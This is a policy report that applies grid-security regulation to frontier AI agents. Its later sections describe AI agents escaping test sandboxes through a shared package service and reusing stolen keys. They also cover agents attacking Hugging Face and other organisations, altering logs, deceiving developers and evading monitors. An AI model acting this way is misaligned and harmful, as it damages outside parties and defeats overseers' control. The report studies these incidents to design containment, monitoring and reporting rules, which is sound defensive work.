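Suppose a small power company has a control-room computer that operators use to open and close switches at several substations. The computer also sends readings to head office, and an engineer sometimes logs in from home to maintain it.

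### Rating systems by the harm they could do

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP) standards. They become mandatory in the US when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) explains that either body can enforce them.

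A company has to rate each system by the damage that its loss or misuse could do to the grid, regardless of how likely an attack is. ReliabilityFirst's *The Lighthouse*, a guide from one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, describes three levels. Major control centres are high impact. Larger control centres, large substations and large generators are medium impact, and everything else the standards cover is low impact. Systems with higher ratings have more requirements. For example, companies must check for new security patches at least every 35 days for medium- and high-impact systems, but not for low-impact ones.

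The control-room computer's rating depends on the power lines it can switch. Under a standard that FERC (2026) approved in March, each line adds points according to its voltage, and a threshold of 6,000 points separates medium from low control centres. Suppose, for illustration, that the company controls six lines worth 700 points each and six worth 250:

6 × 700 + 6 × 250 = 5,700

The control room is low impact, but one more of the larger lines would make it medium. NERC supported this threshold with a field test of 22 companies, some above it and some below. In a range of scenarios, none affected the wider grid badly enough to justify a medium rating. An exemption also covers local networks that mainly serve their own customers and pass little power on to others.

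Most systems on the grid are rated low impact, but an attacker could take over many of them at once and cause much more damage than any single rating suggests. *CIP Roadmap* (Georgoulis, 2026) adds that low-impact systems make up a growing share of what the grid depends on. In Order 918, FERC responded by strengthening the minimum requirements for all low-impact systems instead of moving more of them to a higher rating.

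### Owners who classify their own systems

In the early years of NERC CIP, companies used their own risk assessments to decide which assets were critical. A company that found none escaped most of the duties. Assante (2009), then NERC's chief security officer, told the industry in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* that only 31% of the companies that responded to a survey had identified even one critical asset. The share was 29% among owners and operators of power stations and below 63% among owners of transmission lines.

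These figures don't prove that companies were dodging the rules. Assante noted that most of the smaller companies own nothing that would need the highest priority. FERC (2009) pointed out that the survey gave a small company the same weight as one with many generators. For example, if the 29% of companies that reported a critical asset owned 20 generators each and the other 71% owned one each, the 29% would own 89% of the generators.

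Still, Assante suspected that some companies had missed assets that qualified. Engineers design the grid to survive the sudden loss of any one major part, so few parts look critical on their own. But an intruder can misuse equipment as well as disable it, and can do so in several substations at once. He recommended that companies treat every asset as critical until they had shown that it wasn't.

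FERC had told NERC to add an outside review of companies' lists. In 2013, FERC approved the system of low, medium and high ratings, which uses published criteria and leaves owners less room for judgement. A fixed threshold still gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Under the new scoring, a control centre with 8,000 points would be rated medium, while two with 4,000 each would both be rated low. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had split its control centre to get the lower rating or for technical reasons.

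### Zones, conduits and remote access

The International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission developed IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems. Under these standards, a company divides its network into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. It must also control what passes through each connection between zones, called a conduit.

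The power company could put the control-room computer in one zone and its office computers in another. The conduit between them would let readings out to head office but no commands back in. The engineer's connection from home would be a separate conduit with its own checks. This is much like dividing the furniture retailer's network into parts, but under IEC 62443 the company also decides what kind of attacker each zone should withstand. The standard has four security levels, which are not the same as RAND's levels for model weights:

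| Level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidents and casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and high motivation |

The standard groups its requirements under seven headings: identifying users, limiting what they can do, integrity, confidentiality, restricting data flows, responding to events and keeping the system available. A zone can have a different level for each. The power company might choose level 3 for most but level 1 for confidentiality, because its readings are not very secret. It then compares these targets with what its equipment can do. If the old control-room computer can't require a second proof of identity for remote logins, it falls short of level 3 for identifying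 users. The company could replace the computer or make the engineer log in through a newer server that performs the check.

IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. NERC CIP makes parts of the same approach mandatory, even for low-impact systems. Companies may allow only necessary connections to the control room and must control their suppliers' access. Order 918 also requires them to authenticate every remote user and protect passwords and other login information as they cross the network. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, but companies have longer to comply with the new standard.

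### A shared vocabulary

The Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives engineers, managers and suppliers a common way to describe security work. Version 2.0, published in February 2024, sorts the results an organisation should achieve into six functions.

| Function | What it covers | At the power company |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Setting policy, responsibilities and acceptable risk | The board names the person responsible for control-room security |
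| Identify | Knowing the assets and their risks | The company lists the computer, its software and its connections |
| Protect | Safeguards against an incident | The engineer needs a second proof of identity to log in |
| Detect | Finding possible attacks | Software raises an alarm about strange traffic |
| Respond | Acting on an incident | Staff disconnect the computer and operate the substations by hand |
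| Recover | Restoring normal work | They reinstall the computer from a clean backup |

Govern is new in version 2.0. The framework lists 106 specific outcomes under the six functions without prescribing technologies. A company describes which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then works on the ones it is missing. The power company might find that it has good alarms but nobody on duty at night to act on them.

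This flexibility makes the framework useful to very different organisations, but it also makes for a weak rule, because a company can choose modest targets and meet them all. NIST also doesn't inspect or fine companies.

### From an alarm to a report

Monitoring of low-impact systems has so far focused on suppliers' connections. Under Order 918, the power company will have to look for malicious communications in all outside traffic to and from the control room. Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that the new standard doesn't require companies to act on what they detect. Haddad cited Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, as evidence that intruders can stay in a network if a company detects them but doesn't respond.

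FERC acknowledged the gap but approved the standard. It noted that companies already need a plan for identifying, classifying and responding to incidents, and encouraged NERC to include response times in guidance it is preparing. The objection still seems reasonable, since having a plan doesn't ensure that anyone follows up an alarm. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June and let the test continue.

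Reporting rules add deadlines. Suppose the alarm goes off on Monday morning, and by 9:00 the company knows that an intruder has seriously disrupted its work. In the EU, it would come under NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity in essential and other important sectors. NIS2 would require:

- an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday, including whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected
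- a fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday, with a first assessment of how serious the incident is
- a final report within a month of that notification, covering the likely cause and the measures taken

The early warning can be short because it is meant to alert the authorities while other companies can still protect themselves. NIS2 also requires a company's management to approve and oversee its security measures. For the most important companies, member states must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 is a directive, so each country has to write it into its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline.

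The US counterpart is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022. A company would have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The power company's first report would therefore be due on Thursday morning. If a company failed to report, CISA could subpoena the information and the government could take the company to court.

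These duties depend on a final rule that CISA has repeatedly delayed. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that the agency missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026. CISA also missed its next target, September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the agency sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November.

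Part of the delay comes from the draft's scope. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that CISA estimated it would cover about 316,000 organisations. Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) describes complaints that the draft is too broad, defines incidents vaguely and conflicts with dozens of existing reporting rules. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted a single reporting rule instead of an additional one. CISA has promised agreements to share reports with other agencies, but has given few details. Without such agreements, the power company could spend the first hours of an attack filling in several forms about the same event.

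### Supervising suppliers directly

A power company may rely on a cloud provider or software maker whose systems it can't inspect. NERC CIP regulates the power company, which has to manage this risk through purchasing and contracts. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to the financial sector since January 2025, goes further and puts the most important technology suppliers under direct supervision.

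Each bank, insurer or other financial company in the EU must keep a register of its technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use the registers to find suppliers whose failure could disrupt many companies at once. They consider how many financial companies depend on a supplier, how important those companies are, whether the supplier supports critical work and how easily customers could replace the supplier. In November 2025 they named the first 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

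One of the three authorities then leads the supervision of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to how the supplier handles patches or subcontractors. A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection risks daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

The supplier can decline to follow a recommendation, but has to explain why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order financial companies to suspend or end their use of the service. Supervisors may be reluctant to use this power. They designated these suppliers because customers can't easily do without them, so cutting one off could cause the kind of disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

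### Audits and paperwork

NERC and FERC staff audit power companies periodically. For the control-room computer, an auditor might ask for the list of permitted connections, the settings for remote logins, records from the monitoring software and the incident plan. The company doesn't have to submit these in advance, but it must keep enough documentation to show that it complies. US law allows fines of more than $1 million per violation per day. In 2019, NERC settled 127 violations with one group of companies for $10 million.

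Auditors rely on a company's documents, which gives companies a reason to put effort into documents. FERC estimated the paperwork for Order 918 at 154 hours per company over three years, at a cost of $14,938. It expected a small company to spend another $19,000 or so on putting the standard into practice:

14,938 / (14,938 + 19,000) ≈ 44%

Paperwork accounts for nearly half the expected cost, or about $25 million across the 1,673 US companies that the standards cover. These are FERC's own forecasts, and the agency considers the cost to small companies insignificant.

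Some of this effort is useful. The paperwork estimate includes developing a policy to meet the requirements, and monitoring software can hardly recognise a forbidden connection unless someone has written down which ones are permitted. However, documents are weaker evidence of how people behave under pressure. An auditor can confirm that an incident plan exists, but would learn more by switching off the control-room computer during a drill and timing how long the staff take to start running the substations without it.

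### Twelve years for one revision

Technology can change several times while regulators revise a standard. FERC has explained that the existing NERC CIP standards were written on the assumption that companies would keep their hardware and software on site. That assumption fits poorly with cloud services and with virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several software-based computers.

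NERC's *CIP-002-8 Redline to Last Approved* traces the virtualization changes to Project 2016-02, which suggests that work began in 2016. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) says that in July 2024 NERC asked FERC to approve the changes, that FERC did so in March 2026, and that they take effect in 2028. The whole process will have taken about twelve years. The new scoring for control centres has to wait for these changes, so it can't apply before 2028.

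Much of this time goes on consultation. The new scoring alone went through three 45-day comment periods in 2023 and 2024, each with a vote, before the final ballot. Companies also need time to change equipment that they can't easily switch off. A faster process might produce rules that don't work in a real control room, but NERC sees a problem with the current pace. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that the operating environment is "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development".

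Standards that describe a result tend to last longer than standards that assume a particular technology. A duty to detect malicious communications makes sense for both a physical server and a cloud service, but a duty to guard the server room makes sense only for the physical server. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes NERC's idea of a parallel "100-series" of more flexible standards for cloud and third-party systems. More flexible standards would leave more to the judgement of companies and auditors, and the original classification system had problems where it relied on that judgement.

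### Evidence that rules reduce incidents

There is little direct evidence that these regimes reduce successful attacks. Audit results show whether companies have the required controls, not how many attacks the controls stopped. Better monitoring and compulsory reporting can also raise the number of known incidents even as the actual number falls.

Serious incidents are rare, too, so it takes years to detect an improvement. Suppose each of the 1,673 companies under NERC CIP has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious incident each year. Over five years, that gives:

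1,673 × 0.001 × 5 ≈ 8.4 incidents

A new rule that halved the risk would leave about four incidents, but even if the rule did nothing, there would be an 8% chance of seeing four or fewer. A regulator that compared two five-year periods could easily mistake luck for an effect of the rule, or miss a real improvement.

US states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been exposed. The staggered timing makes the laws' effects easier to study. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used it to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest, and the laws concerned notices to consumers, not the security of control systems. Still, the result suggests that a duty to disclose can reduce harm without prescribing particular safeguards.

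The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, is often cited as an argument for binding rules. Criminals entered the company's office network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, and the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution. Federal cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines were voluntary at the time, while NERC CIP already required a second proof of identity for remote access to many medium- and high-impact grid systems. But NERC CIP is largely limited to control systems, and a pipeline rule with the same limit might not have covered the account the criminals used.

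## Applying these rules to frontier AI systems

A rule limited to control systems, as NERC CIP largely is, might also exclude the sandboxes where OpenAI's agents began their attack in July 2026, because no customer depends on a test sandbox.

Many infrastructure security measures need little change for AI. A developer can list its systems, require a second proof of identity, patch software and keep logs much as a power company does. The rules that need more work are those that assume a system does only what its owner set it up to do.

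### Rating agents by ability and reach

Under NERC CIP, a company rates each system by how much damage its loss or misuse could do. For an AI agent, that damage depends on what the model can do and what it can access.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* grades models by what they can do. In its lowest tier for cyber offence, a model offers about as much help as public sources, or assists with known attack methods. A tier 2 model can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI has a similar scale for loss of control, but calls most of it exploratory.

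Both scales describe the model, not its connections. A regulator could add reach as a second dimension, for example like this:

| | No other systems in reach | The company's own systems in reach | Outside systems in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Low | Low | Medium |
| Tier 2 | Low | Medium | High |
| Tier 3 | Medium | High | High |

An agent's reach should include everything it could access if one barrier failed. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but a single flaw in the package service put the whole internet within reach. A tier 2 model inside one would therefore be high impact, even though it might have looked low impact.

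Rating agents one at a time would also repeat a weakness of NERC CIP, which rates grid systems separately even though an intruder can take over many at once. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Rating a whole test run, or everything that shares one service, would be safer.

A model's abilities are harder to measure than the voltage of a power line. OpenAI treats a single measurement as a lower bound, and has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. In 2009, Assante similarly told power companies to treat every asset as critical until they had shown otherwise.

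OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The PocketOS deletion fell far below that threshold, and the attack on Hugging Face probably did too. A rating system that used only this threshold would leave out most of the operational risk seen so far.

### Network zones with an insider

Under IEC 62443, a company chooses what kind of attacker each network zone should withstand. That attacker usually starts outside the zone, but an AI agent starts inside it, so the zone also has to protect everyone else from the agent.

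Some of the connections run the other way in a sandbox. The power company's control room sends readings out and accepts no commands from the office network, whereas a sandbox needs to let software and data in and as little as possible out. Even a request for a software package is outgoing data, so the strictest design would copy approved packages into the sandbox before the test. The agent would then fail at any task that needed a package nobody had thought to include.

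An agent may also search for a way out far more persistently than an ordinary insider. A wrong setting in a substation can remain for years because nobody looks for it, but when OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, agents regained internet access within a day.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement on AI safety by researchers, companies and governments, cites Anthropic's argument that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. If it restricts only one, an agent can use the other to get around the restriction.

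### Access reviews and new model versions

Many organisations review permissions once a year. This is tolerable for staff whose jobs change slowly, but an agent's needs change with every task. Suppose an agent needs a permission for 20 minutes and nobody withdraws it afterwards. If the next yearly review is six months away, the permission lasts:

182.5 days × 1,440 minutes / 20 minutes ≈ 13,000 times as long as necessary

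Software has to withdraw these permissions when the task ends, since even a daily review would leave most of them open for hours. People can then spend their time reviewing the rules the software uses to grant permissions, and any exceptions that staff have made.

Change control, the procedure for approving changes to a system, needs a similar revision. A power company tests a software update to check that the equipment still works, but a new version of a model may pass that test and still behave differently towards systems it is not supposed to access. In AISI's simulations, for example, GPT-6 Astra completed out-of-scope attacks far more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A company might be able to replace one of those models with Astra by changing a single line in a settings file.

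A new version of a model should not automatically inherit the old version's permissions. It is safer to treat it as a new employee whose habits nobody knows yet. Bengio and colleagues recommend that model developers announce significant changes, and that companies using the model then renew the agent's credentials. They also describe an AWS scheme in which an agent starts under mandatory human oversight, gradually gains independence, and automatically loses some of it after a security event.

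But if every probation lasted three months, some agents would never finish one, because developers release new models several times a year. A company could shorten probation for agents with little reach and keep the full period for those that can change live systems.

### NIST's unfinished adaptations

NIST has several projects to adapt its general security guidance to AI. Many of their names changed in autumn 2026, after an executive order directed US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The new term also covers ordinary AI systems.

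The broadest project adapts the Cybersecurity Framework, which has six functions, from Govern to Recover. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, on 16 December. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, it covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. For each outcome in the framework, the draft adds AI-specific considerations and a proposed priority from 1 to 3.

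The profile is voluntary and supplements the general framework. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes that the profile's broad definition of AI systems includes agents. The profile should help a company decide what to do first but, like the framework, it allows modest targets. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026. In mid-November, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

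A control overlay is more specific because it adapts controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls with additional guidance. NIST plans five overlays, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

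The last three overlays would be the most useful for the problems of 2026, but progress has been slow. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026. It lists no draft for agents or developers.

NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a proposal to give agents their own identities in a company's systems instead of running them anonymously under shared credentials. NIST asked whether those identities should be permanent or tied to a task, and whether permissions should adapt in real time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the project would build on existing standards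 such as OAuth and that NIST accepted comments until 2 April 2026.

This work is relevant because a shared identity was one of OpenAI's problems in July, but an agent with its own identity can still misuse its permissions. In January 2026, NIST also asked companies how they secure agents and measure that security, MeriTalk reported. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* supports industry-led standards meant to let agents act securely for their users and work with one another.

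### Least privilege in two versions

NIST has not published an overlay for agents, so nobody can yet compare its general text on least privilege with an official version for agents from the same catalogue. The closest US text is in the voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly published on 16 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* sets out the relevant passage.

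| Version | What it requires |
|---|---|
| General principle, as Biometric Update puts it | Limit access to "only what is necessary for a specific task" |
| Joint US practices | Limit an agent's access to the information, systems and tools its intended tasks need; use infrastructure only once where possible; restrict network access to a strict list of destinations, through a monitored gateway |
| Singapore Consensus | Give an agent the minimum for its current task and context; adjust this as the task changes; require explicit authorisation for anything more |

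The general principle already refers to a specific task, but organisations can no longer treat a job role as a good enough substitute for one. Under the Singapore version, the agent that fixed the online shop's sales tax could read the bug report and the code, but would need new authorisation before opening a database.

The joint practices add protection in case the permissions fail. With single-use infrastructure, each agent starts on a fresh machine, which the operator destroys afterwards along with anything the agent left there. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found a key that other agents had left in the package service six days earlier. Rebuilding the service for each run would have removed that copy of the key.

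### When the AI system causes the incident

The joint practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Singapore had already published a governance framework for agentic AI, although the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the joint practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents. Bengio and colleagues also draw on *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, earlier guidance from several national cybersecurity agencies.

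The most important addition is the "SI control incident", in which an agent breaks the operator's policies, controls or security measures by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. The system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident it is the target. The agencies also define a near-miss, which could have covered the first signs of trouble in OpenAI's package service.

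The ten practices are ordered by the stages of an incident, from preparation to reporting. The National Law Review quotes advice to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Operators should monitor the model, the software that runs it, the machine and the network, and prevent agents from accessing the monitors. They should also prepare for model output that contains an attack on the monitor that reads it.

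After an incident, the operator should shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones. Before restarting, it should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. If the incident happened during training, the operator must also avoid a recovery that reinforces the behaviour or teaches the model to hide it better.

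This advice applies quite directly to OpenAI's restart on 7 July. The agents then used a different flaw, so the system might have passed a test that only replayed the earlier incident. A test that let agents look for other routes would have been more likely to find the problem.

NIST is also revising its general incident guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split the guidance into one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Participants in a NIST workshop in May saw practical problems with current procedures. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* says that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several connected services, so responders also need to withdraw the agent's credentials. Models can also produce different outputs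 under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) adds that responders who can't tell why an AI system acted or contain it may shut down far more than necessary. It proposes assessing in advance whether an organisation can observe and contain its AI. NIST (2026) found many gaps and open questions in the monitoring of AI systems already in use, so monitoring standards are likely to remain incomplete for some time.

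### Ten principles from Singapore

The Singapore Consensus covers more than the joint practices, which concentrate on incidents in training and testing. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of frontier AI companies and government institutes. Its companion report on agents, published in July 2026, sets out ten principles. The last column below gives the nearest idea in infrastructure security and is not part of the consensus.

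| Principle | What it means for an agent | Nearest infrastructure idea |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Permissions limited to the current task | Access limits |
| Traceable identity | Its own identifier and expiring credentials that it can't pass on | Individual user accounts |
| Auditability | A tamper-evident record of its actions | Logs and audit evidence |
| Validated deployment | Tests and a gradual release suited to its abilities | Change control |
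| Adversarial resilience | Simulated attacks on its tools and checks on its suppliers | Security testing and supplier controls |
| Multi-agent stability | Analysis of how errors spread between agents | Only partial: limits on failures that spread across a grid |
| Runtime assurance | Continuous checks for unusual behaviour, with containment | Network monitoring |
| Interruptibility | A stop mechanism the agent can't alter, and ways to undo its actions | Disconnection and manual operation |
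| Legibility | Reasoning and decisions that people can examine | None |
| Human oversight | Human review of high-stakes or irreversible actions | A second person's approval |

Most of the principles therefore have a counterpart in existing rules, which makes those rules easier to build on. Legibility is the main exception, since a switch has no goals for a power company to work out. Legibility is also an uncertain basis for a rule, as Anthropic found after relying too much on what its models wrote.

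Bengio and colleagues also divide the work among several parties. For least privilege, the agent's developer limits permissions to the task, the company using the agent decides which actions need new approval, and the cloud provider supplies isolated machines. This division fills some of the gaps that appeared between Anthropic and its testing contractor, but it still needs to specify the contractor's role.

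The broad agreement on these principles is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they work. The contributors call their findings exploratory and say that practice is less mature for groups of agents and their suppliers. Much of the evidence is companies' descriptions of their own products. In July, the problem was often that OpenAI had not applied measures it already knew about.

### July 2026 under infrastructure rules

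To judge the existing rules, this report applies them to the failures of July 2026. The verdicts in this table are the report's own analysis, not the findings of a regulator or of the companies. They assume that the rules had covered research and test systems. The incidents in the last row began in April, but Anthropic discovered them in July.

| Control that failed | Nearest rule | Effect of compliance | Why |
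|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandboxes shared a package service and a credential | IEC 62443: control connections between zones | Limited the event | Separate zones and accounts would have hindered cooperation, but the owner may put all sandboxes in one zone |
| The package service could reach the internet | NERC CIP: allow only necessary connections | Stopped it, if the owner listed permitted sites | A firewall outside the service would still have worked after agents took the service over |
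| OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running | Order 918: detect malicious communications | Limited it | Network monitoring could have raised an alarm, but the rule doesn't require anyone to act on it |
| OpenAI resumed tests on 7 July | NIST framework: restore systems safely | No difference | OpenAI had rebuilt the service, and agents then used an unknown flaw |
| A Hugging Face server held broad, long-lived credentials | IEC 62443: limit what each user can do | Limited it | Agents would still have entered the server but could have reached less from it |
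| A stolen administrator key stayed readable until 19 July | Order 918: protect login information in transit | No difference | Agents had stored the copy, and OpenAI didn't know about it |
| An OpenAI machine lacked a recent Linux patch | NERC CIP: check for patches every 35 days | Probably no difference | The flaw had only recently become public, so the next check might have come too late |
| Anthropic's test machines were online | NERC CIP: allow only necessary connections | Stopped it | Comparing the real connections with the permitted ones would have revealed the open route |

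The second row matters most, because the attack on Hugging Face depended on getting out through the package service. But much still depends on how the company interprets "necessary". OpenAI could have argued that its researchers needed general web access. It might also have put Hugging Face on the list as a source of models and datasets, in which case the agents could still have reached it, though they would probably have lost their outside base at Modal.

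The rules work best against open routes and fairly well at limiting what agents can reach afterwards. They are weakest against flaws and stolen keys the company doesn't know about. This judgement relies on hindsight, since the right rule is easy to pick once the agents' path is known. Before July, a company with limited staff might reasonably have put more effort into patching than into its package service.

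### Protecting people outside the system

A more basic objection is that infrastructure rules protect an important service from attackers, whereas an AI system may itself attack others. NIST says its overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. During its tests, Anthropic could have kept its own data secret, intact and available even while its models broke into three other organisations.

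NERC CIP rates a control room by the harm its misuse could do to the wider grid, not only by the owner's losses. The same approach works for AI agents if the rating counts harm to anyone the agent could reach. But power companies know which other companies they are connected to, while an agent on the internet can harm someone its operator has never heard of.

Those people need to learn of an incident quickly. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach. It also reports that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days. A duty to report within 24 or 72 hours helps little in such cases, because the deadline usually runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

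Under the joint US practices, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through. But TechRadar objects that the practices are written for developers, and reports that half of about 30 incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. It proposes that companies watch for agents in their own identity and cloud logs, which the agent doesn't write. Mitiga has a commercial interest in selling such security, but the advice is sound, and Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the July attack.

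The definition of an SI control incident leaves another gap, because the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker. This makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether its model misbehaves by itself, but the harm to the victim is the same either way. A reporting rule for infrastructure would therefore work better if it required reports based on the harm and left investigators to establish the cause later.

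### Testing whether containment works

A company can also meet every item on a checklist and still miss a new way around its controls. An auditor would have checked that the sandbox refused direct connections and that the package service required a login, but neither check would have revealed the previously unknown flaw that agents used in July.

Adding items to the checklist after each incident doesn't solve the problem. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion piece about infrastructure, argues that a completed assessment can't show whether defences and response procedures will work together. It recommends exercises in which all parties agree beforehand on what counts as success. In its example, an analyst detects a stolen credential but doesn't know who is authorised to disable the account.

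For frontier AI, such an exercise could test containment. The developer would build a copy of its test environment with no physical connection to other networks and put a decoy target outside the sandbox. It would tell its most capable model to reach the target, without warning the on-call staff. The developer would record whether the model got out, how long the alarm took to go off, how long staff took to decide on a response, and how many actions the model completed before it stopped.

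The joint practices support much of this. They recommend having both people and AI attack the controls before use, and placing decoys that reveal when an agent is outside its boundary. The Vanguard USA quotes a condition that AI should attack the controls only where out-of-scope actions "could not result in harm to critical systems". ExploitGym was itself a test, so a containment test on the live network could cause the incident it was meant to prevent.

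A successful test also says less about rare escapes than it may seem to. Suppose a model escapes in 1% of runs. The chance that at least one of 300 independent tests reveals this is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If an agent escapes in only one run in 10,000, the same 300 tests would have a 3% chance of revealing it. A developer that launched 10,000 agents would have a 63% chance of at least one escape. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and once one found a way out, it could tell the others. The tests therefore need to include groups of agents that share what they learn.

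Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a copy never matches the live environment exactly. But a containment test can find faults that nobody thought to put on a list, such as the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy network. The checklist is still useful for preparation, because there is little point in running an elaborate escape test if the sandbox has an open internet connection that someone could find in a minute.

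## Who should set and enforce the rules

Almost all security guidance for AI agents is voluntary, including the joint US practices, the Singapore principles and NIST's documents. The rules that bind developers come mainly from AI laws. Those laws deal only partly with credentials, networks and monitoring, because legislators wrote them with catastrophes in mind, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

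### What the AI laws already cover

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers who don't sign must still comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

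The code covers much of the operating environment. A developer states which attackers its defences should withstand, much as under IEC 62443. It then has to manage identities and access, patch its software, restrict the interfaces to the weights and watch for intruders. The code also treats a model that copies itself out or sabotages work as an insider threat, and suggests sandboxes as one defence. The developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

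These duties apply to models that a developer puts on the EU market, including the developer's work on them before release. They may not cover a model that the developer never releases. Most of the damage at Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so even the broadest of these laws might not have covered it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they secure "unreleased model weights", respond to serious incidents, and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The law therefore covers internal deployment explicitly, monitoring indirectly, and permissions only if a developer chooses them as a safeguard.

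Covering internal use is important because developers have their newest models to themselves for some time. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is fairly narrow. A loss of control must be reported if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls must be reported only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI's agents did try to alter logs, but lawyers could dispute whether that was enough to require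 a report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It closely follows SB 53 but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

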